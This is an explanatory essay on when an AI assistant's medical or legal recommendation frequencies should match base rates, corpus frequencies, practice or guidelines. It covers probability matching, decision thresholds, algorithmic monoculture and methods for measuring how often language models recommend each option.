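# When an AI assistant's recommendations should match the frequencies in its training data, and when that is an error

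## Frequencies a recommendation can be compared with

An AI assistant for doctors or lawyers takes a description of a case and recommends an action, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug, filing a motion or settling. Over many cases, it will recommend some options far more often than others. Its *recommendation frequency* for an option is the share of cases in which it recommends that option. A *skew* is any departure of that share from an even split between the options, or from some other stated standard. A skew can be justified. For example, an assistant should suggest a cold more often than a rare tropical fever. A skew that the purpose of the task does not justify is a *distortion*. Telling the two apart requires a *reference frequency* to compare the assistant's recommendation frequency with. Several frequencies could serve as the reference, and they often differ.

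According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries. Just over half concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Many queries fell outside the clinician's own specialty, where clinicians are presumably less likely to notice that an assistant favours one option too much.

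### How a model comes to favour an answer

Such an assistant runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one. They collect an enormous amount of text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and keep the rest as the *corpus*. During pre-training, the model predicts this text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. The result is a base model. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

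Pre-training bases these probabilities on the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as estimating a distribution. Training minimises the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from the corpus, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. The ideal *p̂* is identical to the distribution of the corpus, though reaching it would take an impossible amount of data. *Corpus frequency* is how often an option, or a pairing such as a disease with a group of people, appears in the corpus. If 60% of the passages that continue a given sentence name physiotherapy, training pushes the model towards giving it a probability of 60% at that point.

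In controlled experiments, small models follow corpus frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on text in which a consistent falsehood competed with the truth. When the two were equally common, the models favoured the falsehood in 52.8% of paired comparisons. This rose to 72.2% when the falsehood made up 60% of the text, and to 90.4% when it made up 80%. These percentages indicate little about how strongly the models favoured either version. The match with the corpus is looser where many continuations are plausible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) compared a small model with a larger one from the same family, which stood in for the true distribution. It found that more ambiguous contexts were harder to model even when similar contexts were equally common in training. A treatment question with several defensible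 answers is probably such a context.

In *post-training*, developers then train the base model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. After that, corpus frequency is only a starting point for predicting what the model will recommend, because its answers may blend what is usual with what is desirable. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average of various everyday quantities, for the ideal, and for a spontaneous figure. For daily hours of television, it gave 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous figure fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. However, a habit of answering with small numbers would produce much of this pattern, because many of the spontaneous figures were close to 3 whatever the question (3.7 for calories in a day) and the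 ideal was often zero. In a more convincing second experiment, they described an invented hobby, gave a hundred people's weekly hours and attached a grade to each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous figures shifted towards the hours with good grades.

Developers can turn a general model into a specialised assistant by training it further on medical or legal material, adding retrieval from a chosen library, instructing it how to reason and answer, or combining these. With retrieval, software searches the library for passages relevant to the case and gives them to the model along with the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing treatment decision-making for low back pain*, built a back-pain assistant from GPT-4, retrieval and a prompting method that works through a problem from easier steps to harder ones. The choice of library matters. *Evidence-Grounded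 Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) reports that MIRROR, a system with a curated medical library, answered 87.5% of the questions correctly on an endocrinology examination, 12.9 percentage points more than the best general-purpose model. The paper attributes this result to quality control, better selection of clinically relevant passages, and the ability to trace each answer to its source.

A specialised assistant therefore draws on two bodies of text, the one it learned from and the one it retrieves from, and the frequencies in them can differ. When they do, the assistant can follow the retrieved text over what it learned. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on scenarios built from *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work. On topics with recently revised advice,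 supplying the revised edition raised agreement with current advice by 15 points on average. When given the outdated edition, every model scored lower than it did with no guideline.

### Base rates, evidence and calibration

A *base rate* is how common a condition or outcome is in a stated population; for diseases it is usually called prevalence. The rate depends on the population and the period. According to *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management*, about 619 million people had low back pain in 2020, which is roughly 8% of the world's population. Kamper, Logan and colleagues (2020) cite a lifetime prevalence of around 40% in their review of 26 studies of how doctors treat the condition. These figures can both be right because they cover different periods. Among patients at a back-pain clinic, the rate is close to 100%.

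An overall share counts every case, while a conditional share counts only cases with given features, such as patients over 70 or patients whose pain has lasted three months. The two can support opposite conclusions. In the studies that Kamper and colleagues reviewed, family doctors sent about one back-pain patient in four for imaging, while fewer than 5% of such patients have the serious spinal disease that calls for it. Judged by the overall share, doctors order too many scans. But Kamper and colleagues also cite a review which found that 7 to 28% of referrals were inappropriate and that 60 to 65% of patients with warning signs got no referral, so cutting the overall rate would do nothing for those patients.

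The *evidence base* for an option is the set of studies or authorities that bear on it, judged by their quality as well as their number. Ten small studies without a control group may support a treatment less well than one large randomised trial. In law, a single ruling from the highest court can outweigh dozens of earlier rulings by lower courts. Counting mentions in a corpus does not account for these differences in weight.

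*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues also use, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Language models seldom state a probability unprompted, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and even base models were poorly calibrated on mathematical problems when they reasoned step by step.

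Calibration does not determine how often a model recommends an option. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives physiotherapy a 60% chance of being the best choice in each of 100 cases. If it always recommends the option most likely to be best, it recommends physiotherapy in all 100 cases.

### Five reference frequencies

The most obvious comparison is with frequencies in the training corpus. This can show whether training has passed on, exaggerated or reversed a pattern in the text. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted terms for race near the names of 18 diseases in a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) that resembles the training data of several models. Terms for Black people made up 45.7% of the race mentions, against 12% of the US population, perhaps in part because writers tend to leave "white" unsaid. Terms for Hispanic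 people made up 7.9% of the mentions, against 18.7% of the population. GPT-4's example cases matched neither the text nor real prevalence. They overrepresented Black patients with hypertension far more than the text did, and overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis although the text underrepresented them.

The base rate in the population served is how common a condition is among those people, regardless of what has been written about them. A diagnosis can be compared with it directly. For example, the share of patients for whom the assistant suggests lupus can be compared with the share who have it. For a treatment the comparison is indirect, because the relevant base rate is that of the cases the treatment suits.

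A third possible reference is what practitioners now do, which records make easy to measure for many tasks. But current practice includes practitioners' mistakes. In the better studies that Kamper and colleagues reviewed, only about a fifth of patients with back pain in family practice received education, reassurance or advice on exercise, although guidelines recommend education, reassurance and advice to stay active for all such patients. Up to 30% received opioids, which guidelines reserve for selected patients. An assistant that matched these rates would also offer education, reassurance and advice too rarely.

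Guidelines and binding rules state what should happen in a given kind of case. Actual practice can differ widely from them. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 scenarios, and the plans fully matched the reference work in 50.5% of them. More than half of the scenarios lay outside routine primary care, and busy doctors write short notes, so the figure probably understates how well the physicians do in their own clinics. Guidelines can also conflict. On topics where US and international advice diverge, the Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher, on average, when graded against the US version. A doctor may also depart from a guideline for good reason, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes, but a lawyer has much less room to depart from a statute.

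The last frequency is the one that would result if each person got what was best for them. *Primary Care for Low Back Pain*, a commentary on the review by Kamper and colleagues, distinguishes this from the guideline. It says that reviews summarise evidence, guidelines record what experts and patients agree the evidence means for everyday practice, and a guideline's recommendation is one component of a decision that varies from patient to patient. Most people would choose this frequency as their reference if they could have it, but nobody can observe it directly, because each patient receives one course of treatment and the result of the alternative is unknown. Trials estimate it for groups, and clinicians extrapolate from those estimates.

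### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant reads 100 back-pain cases and recommends physiotherapy in 85 of them. In its corpus, 60% of the passages that name a treatment for back pain name physiotherapy. Clinicians who saw the same 100 patients chose it for 50. A guideline calls for it in 80. (Real rates of referral are much lower than the invented 50%: three of the better studies in the review by Kamper and colleagues put them between 14 and 27% in family practice.)

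Whether the assistant's 85% is too high depends on what it is compared with. It is 25 points above the corpus, and a researcher might suspect that post-training has amplified a pattern in the text. It is 35 points above practice, which a manager whose physiotherapists can take half the patients would see as a serious problem. Compared with the guideline, the assistant is about right, at 5 points over, and the clinicians are far off, at 30 points under.

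We have no figures here for the two remaining reference frequencies. All 100 patients have back pain, so the base rate of back pain among them doesn't help us judge the recommendations. The useful base rate would be how often back pain is likely to respond to physiotherapy, which somebody would have to measure. The share of patients for whom physiotherapy would be best might be, for example, 85% or 40%.

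Even the comfortable comparison with the guideline hides something. Two assistants could both reach 85 like this:

| | Recommended among the 80 cases that meet the guideline | Recommended among the 20 that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Assistant B | 65 | 20 | 85 |

Assistant A recommends physiotherapy to everyone who qualifies and to a quarter of those who do not. Assistant B fails to recommend it to 15 patients who qualify and recommends it to everyone who does not. Both recommend it to the same share of patients overall, and they differ only in the shares within each group. An exact match in the overall total would be no more reliable, since a total of 80 could consist of 60 patients who qualify and 20 who do not.

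A recommendation frequency of 85% can't be judged good or bad until someone has said which reference it should be compared with, and why. Hansen and colleagues take a similar position on text. They see no clear "ideal distribution" for mentions of race and disease, and would judge such associations by the model's goal and by their effects. Where frequencies differ between groups of people, fairness may add other requirements. One possible requirement is base rate tracking, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, under which differences in average scores should mirror differences in base rates. But a fairness criterion like this also needs a reference, and the choice of reference depends on what the person asking wants the assistant to do.

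## Deciding which frequency the task calls for

A doctor might ask an assistant to write example back-pain cases for a class, to predict whether a patient will be back at work in three months, to say what family doctors usually prescribe, or to recommend a treatment for the patient in the room. Each of these tasks has its own reference frequency.

Example cases should match the base rates in the population they represent. If 30% of a clinic's back-pain patients are over 70, about 30% of the example patients should be too. The assistant therefore has to vary its answers, which language models do not always do.

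A prediction should follow how often the outcome occurs among similar patients. The most useful answer is usually the probability itself, because a "yes" could mean 55% or 95%. The tutorial *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* points out that we often need only take note of a probability and can leave the conclusion open.

When a user asks about common practice, the assistant should report what practitioners actually do in a stated place and period. If family doctors send a quarter of their back-pain patients for imaging, the assistant should say so, even though guidelines call for much less. How often a treatment appears in the training data is a poor substitute for records of practice, because people probably write more about new and disputed treatments than about routine ones.

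The right frequency is harder to determine for a recommendation, because it is how often each option would be chosen if every patient got what was best for them, and nobody can observe that. The assistant has to work from the probability that each option suits this patient, and from how much a right choice would help or a wrong one would harm. How often it recommends each option then results from many separate choices. Some questions leave the task unclear. For example, "What do people give for sciatica?" may be a request for the usual practice or for advice, and the two answers can differ.

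### Matching the probabilities or picking the likeliest option

Let *x* be what the assistant knows about a case and *y* the option that is right for it. Suppose the assistant has the correct probability *p*(*y*|*x*) for every case. One way to use it is to sample, so that an option with a 70% chance of being right gets recommended 70% of the time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. Over all cases, the share of recommendations for *y* is then the average of *p*(*y*|*x*), weighted by how common each kind of case is:

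Σₓ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*)

The right-hand side is the base rate, the share of cases for which *y* is the right option. So an assistant that samples from correct probabilities reproduces the base rate exactly. An assistant that samples from calibrated probabilities does too, since these also average out to the base rate.

The alternative is *maximising*, which means always choosing the most likely option. Suppose option A is right for 70% of patients, B is right for the rest, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. An assistant that always recommends A is right 70% of the time. One that matches recommends A to 70% of patients and B to 30%, so it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Matching reproduces the base rate but gives 12 more patients in every 100 the wrong treatment.

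With two options, maximising never does worse than matching by this measure. If the more likely option has probability *q*, maximising is right with probability *q* and matching with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The difference is (1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1), which is zero when *q* is 50%, because both options are equally likely to be right, and when *q* is 100%, because both rules choose the same option.

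How far maximising departs from the base rate depends on how much the assistant can tell about each patient. In this invented example, A is right for 70 of 100 patients in every row:

| Probability that A is right | Matching: patients given A | Matching: correct | Maximising: patients given A | Maximising: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 70 | 58 | 100 | 70 |
| 80% for 80 patients, 30% for 20 | 70 | 66 | 80 | 78 |
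| 100% for 70 patients, 0% for 30 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

When the features of a case identify the right option, as in the last row, the best shares equal the base rate. When the features are less informative, maximising usually exaggerates the majority, even if the model has learned nothing false (training can also amplify a skew in other ways). Maximising can also understate the majority. If option A has a 90% chance of being right for each of 60 patients and a 40% chance for each of another 40, it is right for 70 of them on average, but maximising recommends it to only 60.

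Agreement with the base rate is therefore weak evidence that an assistant recommends well. The matching assistant in the first row agrees with it perfectly but is wrong for 42 patients. Calibration is not sufficient evidence either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns every case the overall base rate. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions.

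People often match anyway. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid adults for guessing which of two shapes held a reward, when one of them held it 70% of the time. Participants chose the better shape about 70% of the time at first, and clearly more often by midway through the 240 trials. They shifted towards maximising faster when there were three shapes, and baboons on a similar task mostly maximised from the start of the comparison. Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and give up the search when it becomes too hard.

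Looking for a pattern is reasonable when there might be one. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* adds that trying the less rewarding option is also worthwhile when the odds change over time or when a reward stays in place until somebody collects it. Odds do change in medicine, and if no patient ever receives option B, nobody will notice if it improves. That is a reason to run a trial, in which patients consent and somebody records the results. Randomly varying an assistant's advice would expose patients to the worse option without teaching anyone much.

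### When one mistake is worse than the other

Being right as often as possible is a sensible aim only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a needless test does 1 unit of harm and a needed test does 19 units of good. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected value of testing is 19*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In general, if a needless intervention does harm *C* and a needed one brings benefit *B*, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *B*).

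Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% risk of a disease. An assistant that picks the most likely answer recommends testing nobody, because each patient is probably healthy, and its total benefit is zero. An assistant that matches the base rate recommends testing ten patients at random. This finds one of the ten ill patients on average, for a total benefit of 19 − 9 = 10. Testing everybody finds all ten, for a total of 190 − 90 = 100. The best recommendation frequency is therefore 100%, even though the base rate is 10%.

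*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes men whose blood shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen. Doctors routinely send all these men for a biopsy, though only a small proportion have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a risk threshold of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

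Their method scores a policy by its *net benefit*, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, after multiplying the false positives by the odds at the threshold. In their hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a second test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Per 100 men, the test sends 13 for a biopsy, of whom 4 have the cancer. With a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3, against 10 − 90/9 = 0 for a biopsy for everyone. With a threshold of 5%, the test scores about 3.5 and a biopsy for everyone about 5.3. So a change in how people value the two mistakes can move the better of these two policies from 13% to 100%, although the men and their cancers are the same. (A prediction model in the same study does better than either policy over most of the range.)

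Reasonable people will set the threshold differently. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. They would not accept a threshold above 20% for a prostate biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a breast sample to an expert for review. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as a needless referral, and at 30% about 2.3 times as much. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts heart attack risk by a tenth, a patient's risk must be at least 10% to justify taking it. If it cuts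 the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. More people should therefore take a more effective drug, even if heart attacks are no more common.

The same arithmetic applies in law. If a motion costs $5,000 to file and would save the client $50,000 if granted, it is worth filing when its chance of success is above 10%, leaving aside other consequences such as annoying the judge. A legal assistant could therefore be right to recommend motions that usually fail.

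An assistant that works this way only needs scores that fall on the correct side of the threshold, as Flores and colleagues note. With a threshold of 5%, mistaking a probability of 3% for 8% changes the recommendation, but mistaking 60% for 90% does not. A wrong base rate can push a score across the threshold, so an assistant may need correcting for the population it serves. When an assistant recommends a test much more often than the disease occurs, a reviewer should work out what ratio of harms would justify that rate and ask whether the patients would accept that ratio.

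### Lists that match a person's past choices

The best-known defence of matching comes from film recommendations. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) considered a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A system that ranks films by the probability that this user will watch them can easily fill a list of ten with romances. In a public dataset of film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth most popular. This user favours romance over action by 70 to 30 (2.33 to 1), so even the tenth romance ranks above the most popular action film.

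Steck worried that such lists would narrow people's interests over time and, on a shared account, crowd out the less active viewer. His remedy re-ranks the list by weighing the films' predicted appeal against a penalty for departing from the user's 70/30 mix. He uses "calibrated" to describe the list's proportions, a different sense from the calibration of probabilities. The later survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) also describes the method as a balance between relevance and past preferences. Steck expected the method to reduce accuracy somewhat, because matching the mix is right 58% of the time, while always choosing the more common kind of film is right 70% of the time.

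Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of this loss comes from measuring the wrong thing. The user will watch one film tonight, so the list is worth as much as its best film. A twentieth romance adds almost nothing to the other nineteen, while a first action film could help a lot if the user wants action. If the values of films within the preferred genre follow an exponential distribution, the value of a list with *a* romances and *b* action films is roughly proportional to 0.7 log *a* + 0.3 log *b*, which is greatest when the list is 70% romance. Maximizing expected value therefore produces variety without a separate penalty.

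But the 70/30 split is a special case. If the films' values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives about 60/40. If a few films are vastly better than the rest, it is better to keep searching the favourite genre, and one such distribution gives 84/16. If films can take only a few distinct values, the best split of a long list is 50/50. Peng and colleagues even find cases in which the less reliable category should get more places, much as shops give more space to ice cream than to milk although customers are more likely to want milk.

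A list of possible diagnoses resembles the film list, since it succeeds if one entry is right. Repeating a diagnosis adds nothing, so proportions hardly matter, and the list should contain each serious candidate once, with priority for those that are likely or dangerous to miss. A single recommended treatment is a list of length one, and the argument from Peng and colleagues supports no variety there, because the one place goes to the option with the highest expected value. A doctor's prescribing history is also a worse target to match than a viewer's tastes, since it includes the doctor's mistakes. The patient's preferences do matter, because they affect how the benefits and harms of each option are weighed.

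### Not knowing which treatment is better

The calculations above took the probabilities as given. Often nobody knows whether A or B is better on average, and if everyone gets the worse one, every patient loses at once. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows how a shared risk of this kind can favour matching. In its model, animals nest in a valley, where the young survive only in sunny seasons, or on a plateau, where they survive only in rainy ones. Three seasons in four are sunny, so the valley gives each animal's young the better chance. In a simulation, a line of animals that always chose the valley grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, and then the first rainy season wiped it out. Choosing the valley 75% of the time gave the highest long-run growth rate. When each animal faced independent weather, always choosing the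 better site gave the highest rate.

This does not apply well to patients. Population growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one generation with no survivors ends the population, whereas benefits to patients add up. If the probabilities are right, giving every patient the option with the higher expected benefit produces the highest expected total, whether or not the patients share a risk.

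A better argument for splitting patients between treatments uses *regret*, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one available. Suppose the evidence shows only that B cures somewhere between 20 percentage points fewer patients than A and 30 points more. The regret could reach 30 points if everyone gets A, or 20 if everyone gets B. If 60% get B and 40% get A, it is at most 12 points, because either 40% of patients miss a gain of 30 points or 60% suffer a loss of 20. No other split has a lower maximum. The 60% comes entirely from the sizes of the possible losses, not from a base rate or the probability that B is better.

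*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) applies this rule to studies with missing data. The rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possibility the data allow. Otherwise, it divides identical-looking patients at random between the two treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a quite different practice that is common in medical trials. Researchers test the hypothesis that a new treatment and the established one have the same average result, and recommend the established one for everybody unless the test rejects that hypothesis. Manski objects more generally to picking one theory from several that fit the data and acting as if it were known to be true.

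There are good objections to splitting. Anyone willing to put a probability on B being better can compute expected benefits, and these favour giving everyone the same treatment unless there is an exact tie. The regret rule is for people who think such a probability would be made up. Another objection is fairness. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws and norms of "equal treatment of equals" often forbid giving similar people different treatments. In the example, obeying them raises the maximum regret from 12 points to 20.

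Even someone who accepts the regret rule should hesitate to let an assistant apply it through random variation in its answers. A health service can announce that it is splitting patients between treatments, set the shares according to the possible losses, and learn from the results. When an assistant's answers vary from one run to the next, the shares depend instead on its training and sampling settings. If two treatments are about equally good, the assistant can say so and let the patient choose based on their preferences.

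### One assistant advising everyone

Another argument for variety is that people can end up worse off when they all take the same advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank independently and disagree about who is best, the second firm gets its own first choice, who can be better on average. Under certain conditions, it is rational for both firms to use the algorithm, even though both would do better if neither did.

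The losses in these examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower in one case. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. When the algorithm was much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it was best. Some other assumptions about the errors removed or reversed the advantage of independent rankings.

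*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) puts a limit on the damage. When firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof starts from the people hired under the best arrangement. If at least half of their total value comes from people whom an earlier firm has already hired in the selfish arrangement, that value is not lost. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who were still free when their firm's turn came, and firms could have had at least that much value by switching their source of advice. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well. The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg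 and colleagues find the bound reassuring, but a loss of up to half could still do serious harm.

Most medical advice does not put patients in competition with each other. One patient's use of a common drug does not stop another from having it, so two doctors can both follow the assistant's first choice. Competition matters more where places are scarce. If an assistant sends every back-pain patient in a city to the same physiotherapy clinic, the later patients would be better off with a different recommendation. An assistant can deal with this by counting a long wait as a disadvantage when it compares clinics.

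Uniform advice can also harm particular people, a concern that Kleinberg and Raghavan mention in addition to their own. Suppose two diagnostic models each miss 10 of 100 patients with a rare disease, but not the same 10. If every clinic uses the same model, the 10 patients it misses get the wrong answer wherever they go, whereas if clinics use different models, a second clinic may diagnose a patient whom the first one missed. The error rate per visit is 10% in both situations, so measuring accuracy at a single clinic would not reveal the difference. The harm is more serious for jobs and loans, because a person whom every employer's or lender's software rejects for the same bad reason has nowhere else to apply.

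This is a good argument for variety between models of similar quality, for example by choosing at random which of several equally accurate models handles each case. Buying from different companies may not provide enough variety if they all trained on the same data. The argument does not support a single assistant recommending a worse option to 30% of patients because that option has a 30% chance of being right. In the diagnostic example, variety adds no errors because both models are equally accurate. Where one model is clearly better, somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a useful second opinion.

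## Measuring how often a model recommends each option

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its assistant recommends physiotherapy for back pain. To estimate this across its patients, the hospital needs to test many cases and make some decisions before the first run. Repeating one typical case a hundred times would measure only how the assistant responds to one patient described in one way.

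### The procedure

The test cases should match the real mix of users, ideally by being a random sample of the queries the assistant receives. Suppose the assistant recommends physiotherapy in 90% of cases of recent pain and 40% of cases of long-standing pain. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 65%, but if 80% of real queries concern long-standing pain, the true figure is 50%. An evaluator who knows the real proportions can correct this by weighting the cases. Cases written by a language model are a poor substitute because they reflect that model's own skews, as GPT-4's example patients did in the study by Hansen and colleagues.

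Each case then needs several wordings that real users might choose, with any options listed in different orders. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked to pick evenly from left, right, up, down and fire favoured "up", but favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with "up" and "down". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that reordering the options or rephrasing the question spread out GPT-4o's answers to survey questions, while changes to spacing and punctuation did almost nothing.

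Each run should start a new conversation, because most users do and because earlier answers influence later ones. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in a single response, the digits repeated in a cycle of ten. With a fixed number of runs, it's usually better to test more cases than to repeat each case more times. A few repeats are still necessary, because recommending physiotherapy 60% of the time overall can mean that 60 patients in 100 are always told to get it, or that every patient is told to get it in 60% of runs and so would get different advice on different days.

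The test should use the same settings as the product, including the model version, the standing instructions, the library the model retrieves from, and whether it reasons before answering. The *temperature* setting controls how random the answers are. The model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the model always picks it. A frequency measured at a temperature of 1 may not hold for a product that runs at 0.

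The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a recommendation. The answer "Stay active, consider physiotherapy, and take ibuprofen if needed" contains three options, with one listed first. If every mention counts, the shares can add up to far more than 100%. Counting only first choices is better when the user will act on one option, as with most treatments. Counting every mention may be better for a list of possible diagnoses. Refusals and unclear answers need their own category, because dropping them raises every other share.

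### How much a hundred runs are worth

If 60 of 100 independent runs recommend physiotherapy, the usual 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096

or roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width takes four times as many runs, so 240 of 400 gives about 55% to 65%.

This calculation fails when the hundred runs come from a few cases. In an extreme example, an evaluator runs each of ten cases ten times, and the assistant recommends physiotherapy every time for six cases and never for the other four. The total is again 60 of 100, but the evaluator has learned about only ten patients. If there are *m* runs per case and the correlation between runs of the same case is *ρ*, the evaluator should divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* before calculating the interval.

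| How the 100 answers were collected | Correlation between runs of a case | Equivalent independent answers | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, one run each | not applicable | 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 10 cases, ten runs each | 0.5 | 18 | 37% to 83% |
| 10 cases, ten runs each | 1 | 10 | 30% to 90% |

The extreme example is plausible. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people and had it answer survey questions as those people would. They ran each of 100 person-question pairs 50 times, and for 57 pairs the answer never changed. More runs of the same prompt would not help, because they reduce only part of the error. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) describes the error from *N* separate runs of a prompt as a fixed part plus noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

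Resampling by case gives an interval without requiring an estimate of *ρ*. From ten cases, a program draws ten at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every run and every wording of each case it draws, and calculates the share of recommendations. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these shares form the interval. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a shopping survey, resampling its 12 sales promotions 10,000 times. With so few cases the interval tends to be too narrow, so a study of a medical assistant should aim for hundreds of cases.

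### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

Counting answers is slow. Two other methods take only one call each, but their results often differ from the counts. One is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, where the developer makes them available. The other is to ask the model what percentage of such patients should get physiotherapy.

Token probabilities belong to pieces of text, and a recommendation can take many forms. "Physiotherapy" and "physical therapy" start differently, which splits one option's probability, while two different treatments can start with the same token. A more serious problem arises when the model reasons before it answers. The overall probability of an answer *a* is

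*P*(*a*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) *P*(*a*|*r*)

where *r* stands for each line of reasoning the model might produce. Suppose half of these lead to physiotherapy and half to exercise at home. After any one of them, the token probabilities will show nearly 100% for the option it has settled on, although the overall figure for each is 50%. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on sampled answers for this reason. Sampling whole answers averages over the reasoning automatically, and it measures what users receive.

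Stated percentages can differ from both because the model is answering a different question. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the difference to the human ratings used in post-training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. Training on such ratings sharpens the model's distribution, so that among equally good answers, each one's probability becomes proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power *γ* greater than 1. With *γ* = 5, for example, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12. If the user asks for percentages instead, sharpening favors the most typical set of percentages, which need not distort the split within that set.

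Ratings can't fully explain this sharpening, because Jang and colleagues also found it in a Mistral model whose published training included no such ratings. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the gap between the model's answers and the requested distribution grew at each stage of post-training, including the first, in which the model only learns to imitate example answers.

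### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang and colleagues made 200 separate calls to GPT-4o for each of several requested distributions, at a temperature of 1. When asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, the model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time, and when the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The model therefore used the instruction only to identify the more likely option.

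Raising the temperature within OpenAI's limit of 2 would not have fixed this. In the 70/30 task, the scores of the two options differed by 14.75, which makes the likelier one about 2.5 million times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1. At 2, it is still about 1,600 times as probable. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

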